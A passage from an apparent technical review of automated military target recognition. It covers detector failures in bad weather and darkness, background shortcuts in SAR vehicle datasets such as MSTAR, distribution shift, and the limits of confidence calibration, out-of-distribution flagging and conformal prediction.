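| Smoke | 30.3% | 31.9% | 39.1% |
| Dust | 16.0% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Smoke and dust reduced the images' contrast by almost the same amount, but YOLOv11 found 39 per cent of the people in one and 6 per cent in the other. Contrast alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard detection is, which supports Ratches's complaint about simple measures of clutter. Only glare also added many false alarms. Faster R-CNN's false alarms rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 97 to 51 per cent.

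The detectors did worse in rain on the other image collection, where none found more than 6 per cent of the people. The simulated streaks scale with the size of the frame. Frames in that collection are much larger, but most of the people in them are not, so each streak covers more of a person. Recall in rain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the targets in pixels.

The low-light setting leaves about 4.5 per cent of the original light, which corresponds to a dim dusk. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the detectors' average precision, which does not depend on any one threshold, was also practically zero. On 300 real night photographs from another collection, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people. Those photographs show lit city streets unlike the training images, so darkness explains only part of that failure. The researchers, from an American high school,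 have released their code and results.

Thermal cameras work in the dark, but bad weather can still make detection less accurate. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) took a detector trained on colour photographs and retrained it to find pedestrians in thermal images from street cameras. Its average precision was 93.7 per cent on the original images, 50.9 with simulated fog and 13.5 with simulated snow. The version without thermal retraining scored lower on the original images (71.2 per cent) but higher with simulated snow (33.7). The fog and snow were image filters, and real snow also changes the temperature of the ground and of the vehicles on it, so these figures are no substitute for a winter trial. Bloomberg's figure for Maven also suggests that snow reduces accuracy, but no published test supports it.

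### Remedies and their measured gains

The easiest remedy in these studies needs no new images. Medeiros and colleagues averaged each adjustable number in the retrained thermal detector with the corresponding number in the original colour detector. Average precision in simulated snow rose from 13.5 to 66.0 per cent, and rose slightly on the original images, to 96.1. Training on darkened images, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani tried, helped less. Recall at the darkest setting rose from zero to between 6 and 19 per cent, depending on the detector. On the real night photographs, however, the retrained YOLOv11 found only 4 people, up from 2, so gains on simulated weather evidently need checking against real weather. The retraining also made RT-DETR worse in most other conditions.

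Adding a thermal camera has a clearer benefit. In aerial video of red deer, *When One Modality Is Not Enough* (2026) reports average precision of 56 per cent for colour images and 74 per cent for thermal, on a strict version of the measure that also rewards accurately placed boxes. The gain could be smaller for a parked tank, which, unlike a deer, may not be warm. *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (2026) reports a mean average precision of 66.3 per cent for a drone that combines colour with an event camera, which records only changes in brightness, and 83.4 per cent for one that combines colour with thermal.

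Merging two images does not always improve on the better image alone. In *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), one method of merging thermal and visible images of drones beat the visible camera but not the thermal one. The software often aligned the two views of one drone but left other objects misaligned. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) describes merged images of people behind vegetation as clearer, but this judgement comes from example pictures, not a measured rise in recall.

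Higher resolution puts more pixels on the target, if the software keeps them. Many detectors shrink an image before analysing it, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) warns that this can erase the detail of small targets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore cut their largest frames into 20 overlapping tiles. Van Woerden and colleagues give some idea of the gain from finer analysis by comparing two otherwise similar CLIP models, one that divides each image into patches 32 pixels wide and one that uses patches 16 pixels wide. The finer patches raised accuracy on clean images from 31.0 to 34.8 per cent. In simulated snow, averaged across all levels of cover, the coarser model kept 50 per cent of its clean accuracy and the finer one kept 60 per cent. On targets behind vertical bars, however, the finer model did worse.

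Tracking over time works well against errors that come and go. Suppose a detector finds a vehicle in 80 per cent of frames and mistakes a certain patch of ground for one in 1 per cent of frames, and that its errors in each frame are independent. If the system reports only what it detects in at least three of five frames, it finds the vehicle 94 per cent of the time and flags the patch about once in 100,000 sets of five frames. Errors caused by clutter are not independent, because a rock that looks like a vehicle in one frame usually looks like one in the next. Looking for movement or change avoids this problem, since rocks don't move, and Ratches reports some success with both methods, though he gives no figures. But this approach misses a vehicle that was parked before the first image, and when the camera is on a moving ground vehicle, the software can mistake the camera's motion for the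 target's.

The deer study shows that such errors can persist. Its software tracked animals separately in the colour and thermal video. Accepting any long, confident track from one camera alone would have added six tracks that matched no animal. Five came from one flight over dense canopy, where the software had followed parts of the background.

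## Dataset bias: recognising the background instead of the vehicle

Background can also mislead a model during training. The usual illustration is a story about the US Army, in which researchers train a neural network on photographs of a wood, some with tanks behind the trees and some without. The network correctly sorts these photographs and others from the same two sets that the researchers kept out of training, but it fails on a new batch. Someone then notices that the original tank photographs were all taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather.

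The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects many versions of it, found no primary source for any of them. The versions disagree about whether the tanks were American or Soviet, and about whether the network had picked up on the weather, the time of day or how a laboratory had developed the film. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who wrote the earliest printed version in the collection in 1992, called it a legend, but Hubert dropped that word when he retold the story in a book the same year. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate attempt to trace the story, considered a widely used image collection as the origin and ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

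The most likely origin of the tank story is an objection that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a talk about half a century before he described it in a 2013 email. The talk was on a network that detected tanks, and Fredkin recalled objecting that the picture with tanks was plainly taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. He did not claim that anyone had tested this. The talk may have been about a system by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, which looked for tanks in aerial photographs. Reports from that project describe a processing step that removes absolute brightness, and Kanal remembered the method working well enough for the army to declare the results classified.

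*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the story exaggerates a real problem. Engineers now routinely even out the brightness of images, alter them at random during training, and start from networks that have already learned from a million varied photographs. These practices make it unlikely that a network would learn to recognise sunny weather instead of tanks. However, they have not stopped networks from relying on the ground around a vehicle in radar images, and the evidence for this is far better than for the tank story.

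### Bias, wrong labels and too few images

Dataset bias is a pattern in the training images that does not hold where people use the model. A shortcut is a cue that a model uses to separate classes, other than the object itself. In the tank story, the bias is that tanks and sunshine always appeared together, and the shortcut is brightness. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, attribute such biases to how people collect images. A background does not indicate which vehicle stands on it, but if each class has its own background, the two become correlated in the data.

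A labelling error is a different fault. In the story every photograph had the right label, so checking the labels would have found nothing.

Bias also differs from having too few examples. A network that has memorised the quirks of a few training images does worse on held-out images from the same collection, and adding more images of the same kind reduces this problem. A network trained on a biased collection does well on the held-out images because they contain the same regularity, and adding more images from the same source only makes the shortcut look more reliable. Some versions of the tank story confuse the two faults by having the network fail on the held-out photographs. Greater variety does help against bias. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) suggests that a huge collection of vehicles in diverse surroundings could stop a classifier from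 associating targets with their backgrounds, and contrasts this with the small radar collections researchers actually have.

### How the ground came to identify the vehicle in MSTAR

Sandia National Laboratory collected the MSTAR images in the 1990s. They show ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, all the images of one type often have the same background. A network can therefore learn to identify a T-72 or a bulldozer by the ground around it.

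All the scenes are flat grassland, so it may seem surprising that the patches differ at all. Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of the vegetation all affect radar echoes. They measured one resulting difference, the signal-to-clutter ratio:

SCR = 20 log₁₀ (mean pixel value of the vehicle / mean pixel value of the clutter)

A ratio of 14 decibels means that the vehicle's pixels are on average five times as bright as the ground's. Each vehicle type in MSTAR has its own typical ratio, and both this ratio and the texture of the ground are about the same in the training and test images. Since the standard test reuses the same vehicles on the same ground, a network that has learned to recognise the ground loses almost no accuracy on it.

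It is less clear why the backgrounds match the vehicle types so closely. Mousa Shaya notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that the collection details that might explain this are not public.

### Hiding parts of the image

Researchers have known about the problem for two decades. Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, as summarised by Shaya, showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating such scores to real conditions. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified over 40 per cent of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In the same year Heiligers and Huizing mapped which pixels most influenced a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy, and found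 that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR images and then blacked out parts of the test images. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow (the dark area behind it that the beam does not reach) and the surrounding clutter. The table gives the network's accuracy across all ten vehicle types and for three of them: the BRDM-2 scout car, the ZIL-131 lorry and the ZSU-234 anti-aircraft vehicle.

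| Visible part | All types | BRDM-2 | ZIL-131 | ZSU-234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 88% | 97% | 4% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% | 13% | 74% | 72% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 9% | 34% | 99% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 3% | 36% | 99% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 3% | 48% | 4% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 37% | 97% | 4% |

On average, hiding the clutter reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the results differed widely between vehicle types. The network recognised the ZSU-234 by the vehicle itself, as it should. It recognised the BRDM-2 in 88 per cent of images with the vehicle hidden, but in only 3 per cent of images showing the vehicle alone. The ZIL lorry's 97 per cent with the vehicle hidden looks even worse, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that "ZIL" may be the network's default label when it is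 uncertain, in which case it would be scored as correct on almost any altered image of the lorry.

The method has a weakness, because the network had never seen an image with a black hole in it. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the hole rather than the missing information. Blacking out the shadow probably did less harm partly because the shadow was already dark. The test shows how one trained network behaves when part of its input is removed. To measure how much information a region holds, researchers have to train a new network on that region alone. Heiligers and Huizing did so with vehicles cut out along their outlines and reached 97.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 34 per cent for the vehicle-only images in the table.

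### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The accuracies in the table are hard to turn into a single figure for the clutter, because its effect depends on what else is visible. Li and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Each player gets the difference that he or she makes on joining, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled. Here the players are the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter. If v is the network's score when it sees only the listed regions, the clutter's value is

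φ(clutter) = ⅓[v(clutter) − v(nothing)] + ⅙[v(clutter, vehicle) − v(vehicle)] + ⅙[v(clutter, shadow) − v(shadow)] + ⅓[v(everything) − v(vehicle, shadow)]

With the accuracies that Belloni and colleagues found, and 10 per cent for a completely black image, the clutter's value is (23 − 10)/3 + (65 − 34)/6 + (27 − 16)/6 + (98 − 33)/3 = 33 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 41.5 points to the vehicle and 13.5 to the shadow. The three values add up to the 88 points between guessing and the accuracy on the full image, so the clutter's share is 37.5 per cent.

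Li and colleagues applied the formula to the score that a network gives the correct class, filling hidden regions with faint noise instead of black. Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share, with only 27 per cent for the vehicle, and also the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent. A buyer who chose by benchmark score would have picked the network that used clutter most. But accuracy and clutter use did not always go together. The network with the smallest clutter share scored 97.2 per cent, higher than most of the others.

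In one of the smaller networks, A-ConvNet, the clutter's share rose early in training. For the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, the vehicle's contribution was negative, which means covering the vehicle raised the score for the right answer.

### Shaya's background tests on old and new data

MSTAR is old and small, so newer datasets may not share its faults. Liu and colleagues contrasted their own dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which covers several scenes, with MSTAR, in which target and background are linked. Shaya tested whether the new dataset had removed the shortcut, in a preprint that also tests changes of radar angle and vehicle types missing from part of the training data.

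Shaya used a ConvNeXt network that had already learned from ordinary photographs, and trained it separately on three versions of the images. The first version was the whole image. In the second, a black square covered the vehicle and a margin around it. The third kept only a square around the vehicle and blacked out the rest. The squares had the same size for every vehicle in a collection, so they could not give away its dimensions. The results are averages over three training runs:

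| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Square around vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

With the vehicle blanked out of the MSTAR images and only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide left, the network still identified 73 per cent of the vehicles. The vehicle and the ground each contain enough information to identify most images, so this result does not mean that 73 per cent of the network's normal accuracy comes from the background.

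The shortcut was just as strong in ATRNet-STAR, where the score of 63.3 per cent was 25 times the rate for guessing. The vehicles are not always in the middle of these images, so Shaya also trained a network on only the position of the black square. It scored 5.2 per cent, so the position reveals very little about the vehicle. A likely reason for the shortcut is that the standard test splits the images randomly into training and test sets, although pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates. Many test images therefore show a patch of ground that also appears under the same vehicle in the training set. Recording several scenes does not help much if every scene is in both sets.

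In the harder test, where the city, factory and wood were new to the network, the background lowered its score. The network scored 8 points higher when given only the square around the vehicle, with gains in all three scenes. A network given only the background scored 75.6 per cent on held-out images from the training scenes, but 6.9 per cent in the new scenes. These results are direct evidence of the background interference that Liu and colleagues suspected.

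The same comparison shows that the background is not the main cause of the failure. Accuracy on whole images fell 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones, from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent. Accuracy on only the square around the vehicle still fell 64 points, from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. Leftover background may explain part of that fall, because the square is 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle only about 45, so roughly two-thirds of the square is not vehicle. The rest presumably comes from the effect of clutter on the vehicle itself, such as trees covering it, and from the smaller training set.

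Shaya then repeated the tests with SARATR-X, which had been trained to fill in hidden patches in about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, about 4 to 6 points above ConvNeXt, though the two scored nearly the same on whole images. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent on whole images and 26.1 per cent when shown only the square around the vehicle. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does, and suggests that filling in patches of terrain may have taught it what terrain looks like, though no experiment has tested this.

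The conclusion is slightly too strong. The score of a network trained only on backgrounds measures how well it can use the background, not how much it would rely on it if the vehicle were also visible. The new scenes test that reliance more directly, and there removing the background helped both networks by similar amounts, 9 points for SARATR-X and 8 for ConvNeXt. The results do establish that training on more radar images did not remove the shortcut. The low scores in new scenes do not show which network is better, because Liu and colleagues found the opposite order with a different training procedure.

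The preprint has a single author, and its main results come from one training procedure for each network. ATRNet-STAR contains cars, buses and lorries rather than tanks, so the size of the effect could differ for military vehicles. Shaya also capped the training images per type in the standard test, so the network scored 90.8 per cent, below the 96.0 that Liu and colleagues report for a ConvNeXt trained on all the data. But the MSTAR result agrees with many earlier studies, and Shaya has published the code.

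### Removing the shortcut

The most direct remedy is segmentation, or cutting the vehicle out of its surroundings before the network sees it. Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2 per cent on cut-out vehicles, only 0.4 points below their network's score on whole images, so segmentation sacrifices little accuracy on MSTAR. However, it needs a reliable outline. The outlines that researchers use for MSTAR come from three-dimensional computer models of the known vehicles, and Li and colleagues note that some of them do not quite match the radar image. Software in the field would have to outline a vehicle before identifying it. Cutting along the outline also removes the shadow, which contains information about the vehicle's shape. Heiligers and Huizing reached 77.0 per cent from shadows alone.

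Another approach is to vary the ground around the vehicle during training. Geng and colleagues, whose study Shaya also summarises, found that accuracy on MSTAR falls to between 50 and 60 per cent when other clutter replaces the clutter in the test images. Replacing clutter at random in the training images should teach a network not to rely on it. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* builds on this idea by generating variants of an image with different clutter and training the network to represent them alike. However, a pasted vehicle may not look quite like one that the radar recorded on that ground, and the network could learn to rely on visible seams instead.

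Li and colleagues changed only the brightness of the background clutter, so that every vehicle type had a similar range of signal-to-clutter ratios. The clutter then contributed a smaller share to the networks' classifications, which confirms that brightness was part of the shortcut. Networks with many parameters still used the clutter, probably through its texture, which the method does not alter.

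Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, tried to correct the network rather than the images. They treat the background as a confounder, a factor that distorts the apparent link between a vehicle's features and its class. A second network looks at the image and produces a set of weights, which multiply the features that the first network has extracted. The training program then minimises

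total loss = ordinary classification loss + λ × (classification losses on the reweighted features)

where λ controls how much the second part counts. The hope is that the weights will turn background features down and vehicle features up. On the standard MSTAR test, accuracy rose from 92.8 to 98.6 per cent for one common network, VGG16, and from 98.4 to 99.2 per cent for A-ConvNet. On T-72s other than the one in the training images, VGG16 improved from 90.9 to 94.0 per cent.

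These gains are poor evidence that the method removes background bias. The loss does not identify which features belong to the background. It rewards the second network for any weights that make the class easier to predict, and in MSTAR the background helps to predict the class. Higher accuracy on MSTAR could therefore come from better use of the vehicle, better use of the background, or the extra network itself. A test on new backgrounds could have distinguished these explanations, but Dong and colleagues do not report one.

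Dong and colleagues turned to the method after finding that accuracy fell as they showed their networks more of the ground around each MSTAR vehicle. Shaya found almost no difference, with a slight advantage for the whole image. The two studies used different networks, and Dong and colleagues did not randomly alter their training images, so the same background clutter may reduce a weaker network's accuracy but improve a stronger one's. In either case, the score on whole images does not show which part of the image produced it. Shaya recommends that researchers publish background-only and vehicle-only scores beside every accuracy figure, which requires two extra training runs.

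### When the surroundings are real evidence

In radar images, a model can have good reason to use pixels outside the vehicle's outline. Some of the beam bounces between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, and these delayed echoes appear beside the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues point out that the echoes carry information about the vehicle's height and three-dimensional structure, so part of what looks like reliance on clutter could be legitimate. The echoes cannot explain much of Shaya's result, however. The vehicles in MSTAR are only about 40 pixels across and most such echoes should fall close to them, yet accuracy hardly changed when the black square covering the vehicle grew from 64 to 96 pixels across. A background-only network that relied on these echoes should also have kept more of its accuracy in new scenes.

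The broader objection is that an object's location is evidence of what it is. Human analysts use this evidence all the time, since a boat-shaped blob in a harbour is more likely to be a boat than the same blob in a field. But it is reliable only where the habits behind it hold. A reader of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* recalled a lecturer from Czechoslovakia who expected to see tanks on a motorway, while most British people did not. Each expectation may have been reasonable in its own country. The patches of grass in MSTAR are not reliable evidence even in this limited sense, because they reflect where a collection team happened to put each vehicle, which has nothing to do with where it would be found in a war.

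Even when context is good evidence of what a vehicle is, a reviewer who doesn't know that the model has already used it may count it twice. Suppose a vehicle's appearance makes it three times as likely to be a launcher as a lorry, and its location, independently, makes it four times as likely. If the two were equally likely to begin with, the combined odds are 12 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. A reviewer who sees that score and raises the odds fourfold again because of the location arrives at 48 to 1, or 98 per cent. If the model scored only the vehicle, the reviewer could add the location once, and it would be easier to see when a strike rested mostly on where the vehicle was parked.

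## Changed conditions, unknown vehicles and misplaced confidence

A new background is one example of distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. Even a model that relies on the vehicle rather than the ground around it can fail when other conditions change.

Researchers use the term covariate shift for changes in how vehicles from the training data appear in new images. A higher drone captures more of a tank's roof and less of its side. Winter puts snow on the hull, and another region has different soil, buildings and objects that resemble tanks. A replacement camera may have lower resolution, and a newer variant of the tank may carry extra armour. Semantic shift occurs when the object belongs to a class absent from training, such as a vehicle that the opponent has just brought into service. Most methods for spotting unfamiliar images deal only with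 semantic shift, according to *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025).

Label shift is a change in how common the classes are. It caused the model's low precision in the earlier example with 10,000 vehicles.

### The Air Force missile test

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first worked on data from a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Defense One originally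 reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) listed in its news digest of 13 December.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles had all changed. A missile on its launcher has a very different outline when seen from above, though Defense One calls the change "a subtle tweak". Because all three changed together, the test cannot show which caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

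It is also unclear which error measure Simpson's 25 per cent refers to or how many images it covers, as was the case with Maven's early figures. The 90 per cent could be an average confidence score or the share of cases in which the score was high. A 2026 Air Force Times article describes the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The case is good evidence that a model's confidence can stay high while its accuracy collapses, but it is little help in estimating how often this happens.

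### Changing only the radar angle

Shaya's preprint, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, isolates one of these changes, the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. ATRNet-STAR, the collection of 40 civilian vehicle types from the background tests, has images at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on all 14 combinations of one, two or three of these angles and tested each network on the angles left out of its training. Every network was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, so training on more angles did not mean training on more images.

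| Gap to nearest training angle | Results | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 20 | 57% | 37–73% |
| 30° | 6 | 39% | 30–47% |
| 45° | 2 | 26% | 22–30% |

Guessing would score 2.5 per cent, and networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on held-out images from that angle. (The six separate results at 30 degrees average 38 rather than 39 per cent.) In the usual MSTAR experiment, the training and test angles differ by only about two degrees, so a score of 99 per cent there is almost no evidence that a network can handle larger changes in angle.

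Training on more angles did not improve accuracy. At a gap of 15 degrees, mean accuracy was 58 per cent with one training angle, 57.5 with two and 56 with three. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent at 45 degrees, but 63.9 per cent when half its training images came from 15 degrees, presumably because it had fewer images from the more useful angle. Shaya did not test adding images from a new angle while keeping all the old ones, as an armed force normally would.

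Accuracy depends on more than the size of the gap. The 15-degree change from 45 to 60 degrees gave an accuracy of 41.6 per cent, about the same as the 30-degree change from 15 to 45. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the strongest reflections change fastest at steep angles, but has not tested this.

### Vehicles missing from the library

Armed forces rarely have images of every vehicle from every direction. Shaya simulated this gap by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and ten other types at only one. The test used the angle missing for those ten. Shaya rotated which types lacked that angle so that each type was covered, and gave every type the same total number of training images.

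| Angle with images of all types → test angle | Accuracy if no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types if the other 30 do | Missing types labelled as one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding 60-degree images of most vehicle types to the training library made the network worse at recognising the types that still had none. In the last row, every training image at 60 degrees showed one of the 30 fully covered types, so any sign of a steep view, such as a short shadow, reliably ruled out the other ten. Using this shortcut lowered the loss in training, but it failed in the test, where those ten types also appeared at 60 degrees. When the network misidentified one of them, it chose one of the 30 covered types 98 per cent of the time, compared with the 77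 per cent expected if the errors had been spread evenly across all the wrong labels.

This fault is easy to overlook. The same network identified 68.6 per cent of the covered types correctly at 60 degrees, so a buyer who ran only that test would see a fairly competent system. Shaya warns that a gap in the library leads to a "confident" identification of some other vehicle. The results show that the identification is usually wrong, but they include no confidence scores.

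If a vehicle type has no training images, the model's list of types doesn't include it. When the model reports such a vehicle and has to pick a type, it will always pick the wrong one.

### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90 per cent chance

A naming network first computes a raw number z for each of its K classes. It then usually applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total:

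score of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that nothing in this formula makes them match how often the network is right. If the raw numbers for a T-72, a T-80 and a lorry are 4, 2 and 1, the T-72 gets a score of 0.84. If training had doubled all three numbers, the network would appear more certain, with a score of 0.98, but its ranking and accuracy would be the same.

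Training tends to push scores upwards. Raising the score of a correct class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from about 0.1 to 0.01, so training keeps increasing the network's raw outputs even after it has classified every training image correctly. The scores also compare the listed classes only with each other, so an unlisted vehicle can get a high score for one class because it looks even less like the others.

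Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among detections with a score of 0.8, a calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time. Engineers usually measure the disagreement by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N detections into groups by score and average the gap between accuracy and mean score, weighting each group by its number of detections n:

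ECE = sum over groups of (n / N) × |accuracy − mean score|

Here is an invented example with 100 detections:

| Scores in group | Detections | Mean score | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A commander who acts only on scores above 0.8 might expect one error in 20 but would get one in four. If Simpson's two figures are averages over the same detections, the ECE in his test was at least 0.65, because the ECE can't be lower than the difference between the two averages, however the detections are grouped.

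A model can have a low ECE without being useful. One that gives every detection a score of 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't separate correct detections from wrong ones. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that ECE depends on how the engineers choose the groups and is unreliable for small test sets. ECE also leaves out missed vehicles, which have no score, and this is a serious gap when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a detector applied to a new collection of street images erred mostly by missing objects.

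### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw numbers by a constant T, chosen so that the scores fit a set of labelled images. In the example above, a T of 2 would lower the T-72's score from 0.98 back to 0.84. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the model makes as many errors as before. The method also assumes that the labelled images resemble those the model will be used on, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that other common corrections share this assumption.

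When the assumption fails, the correction can make calibration worse. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested older and newer networks on ordinary photographs and on increasingly degraded versions of them. Older networks were overconfident and became more so as the images got worse. Newer ones, including ConvNeXt, were underconfident on clean photographs, where temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But degrading the images generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, and the newer networks' underconfidence had partly offset this. Correcting the scores on clean images removed that offset. For EVA, another newer network, scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the second most severe level of degradation and by 0.034 at the most severe.

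A modern military model may not be cautious in the same way. Hekler and colleagues found that the results from ordinary photographs carried over poorly to medical images, and they did not test radar or thermal images.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks to find ways of correcting a model's confidence that still work under realistic shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or photographs from another region. Starting from a large pretrained network helped, and so did combining the outputs of several networks. For a single network, adding a few unrelated images to the set used for correction reduced its overconfidence under shift. These gains often came with worse calibration in familiar conditions, so a military force would have to decide which conditions matter more.

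### Spotting unfamiliar images

A system could also try to recognise that an image is unlike its training data and leave the identification to a person. An older approach rejects any image whose highest class score is low. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that this assumes unknown objects get low scores. Simpson's test shows that high scores can be badly misleading, though the missiles in it were not a new class.

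Rainey and colleagues, at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested a method that does not use the scores. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten MSTAR vehicle types, with heavy random noise added. Just before naming a vehicle, each network represents the image as a list of 256 numbers. The method measures how far this list is from the nearest one in a reference set that resembles the training images. It flags the new image as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds that of 99 per cent of the reference images. The table gives the range for four networks.

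| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at similar radar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, at a steeper angle (30°) | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The method flagged every picture of pure noise and every photograph of a small everyday object, but it did not reliably predict errors on vehicles. It flagged far more of the simulated images without noise than of the real images at similar angles, yet the networks identified the simulated ones more accurately. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate, although that test had only 114 images of two vehicle types. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is not a good proxy for poor performance.

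The flags were still somewhat useful. On the 1,345 real images at similar angles, the best network made 172 errors, and 96 of them were among the 432 images that the method flagged. A system that abstained on those 432 would have avoided more than half its errors, but it would also have sent 336 correct identifications to an analyst. Its remaining identifications would still have been wrong 8 per cent of the time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many analysts are free.

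Everyday objects are also an easy test of unknown classes, because a new tank looks much more like the tanks in the training data than a toy does. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for finding unknown objects, therefore separates near, far and farther unknowns. It counts both unknown objects labelled as a known class and unknown objects the detector overlooks, which a method that flags suspect detections cannot catch.

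Shaya proposes using information the radar operator already has. For each candidate vehicle type, the software would compute the gap between the image's angle and the nearest angle in the library, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This works when the network's confidence is misleading. But the software must check every plausible type, not only the one the network predicts. In the missing-vehicle experiment, the network usually predicted a type that had library images at exactly the right angle, so checking that type alone would have found no gap. Checking every type could mean sending analysts every image taken at an angle that is missing for any type. The rule also can't catch a vehicle that isn't in the library.

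### Lists of possible classes

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list of classes that should include the true one with a chosen probability, say 90 per cent. Engineers might start with 99 labelled images that were not used in training. For each image, they subtract the model's score for the true class from 1, so a larger result means a worse prediction. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. If it is 0.7, the list for any new image contains every class with a score of at least 0.3. Scores of 0.55 for a T-72, 0.35 for a T-80 and 0.10 for a lorry would give the list "T-72, T-80".

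The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated, but it requires the new image to be exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every order of the 100 images is equally likely. The new image's result is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of falling within the first 90. If the new image is taken from a steeper angle, its result will probably rank near 100, and the argument fails. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of exchangeability all too common.

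*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the guarantee failing on medical images from a new domain, and also when only the proportions of the classes changed. Even without such changes, the 90 per cent is an average over all images. If 95 of 100 vehicles are lorries and five are tanks, the lists can meet the target by including the correct class for 90 of the lorries and none of the tanks. The guarantee also does not apply separately to short lists, so a list with only one class on it may have less than a 90 per cent chance of being right.

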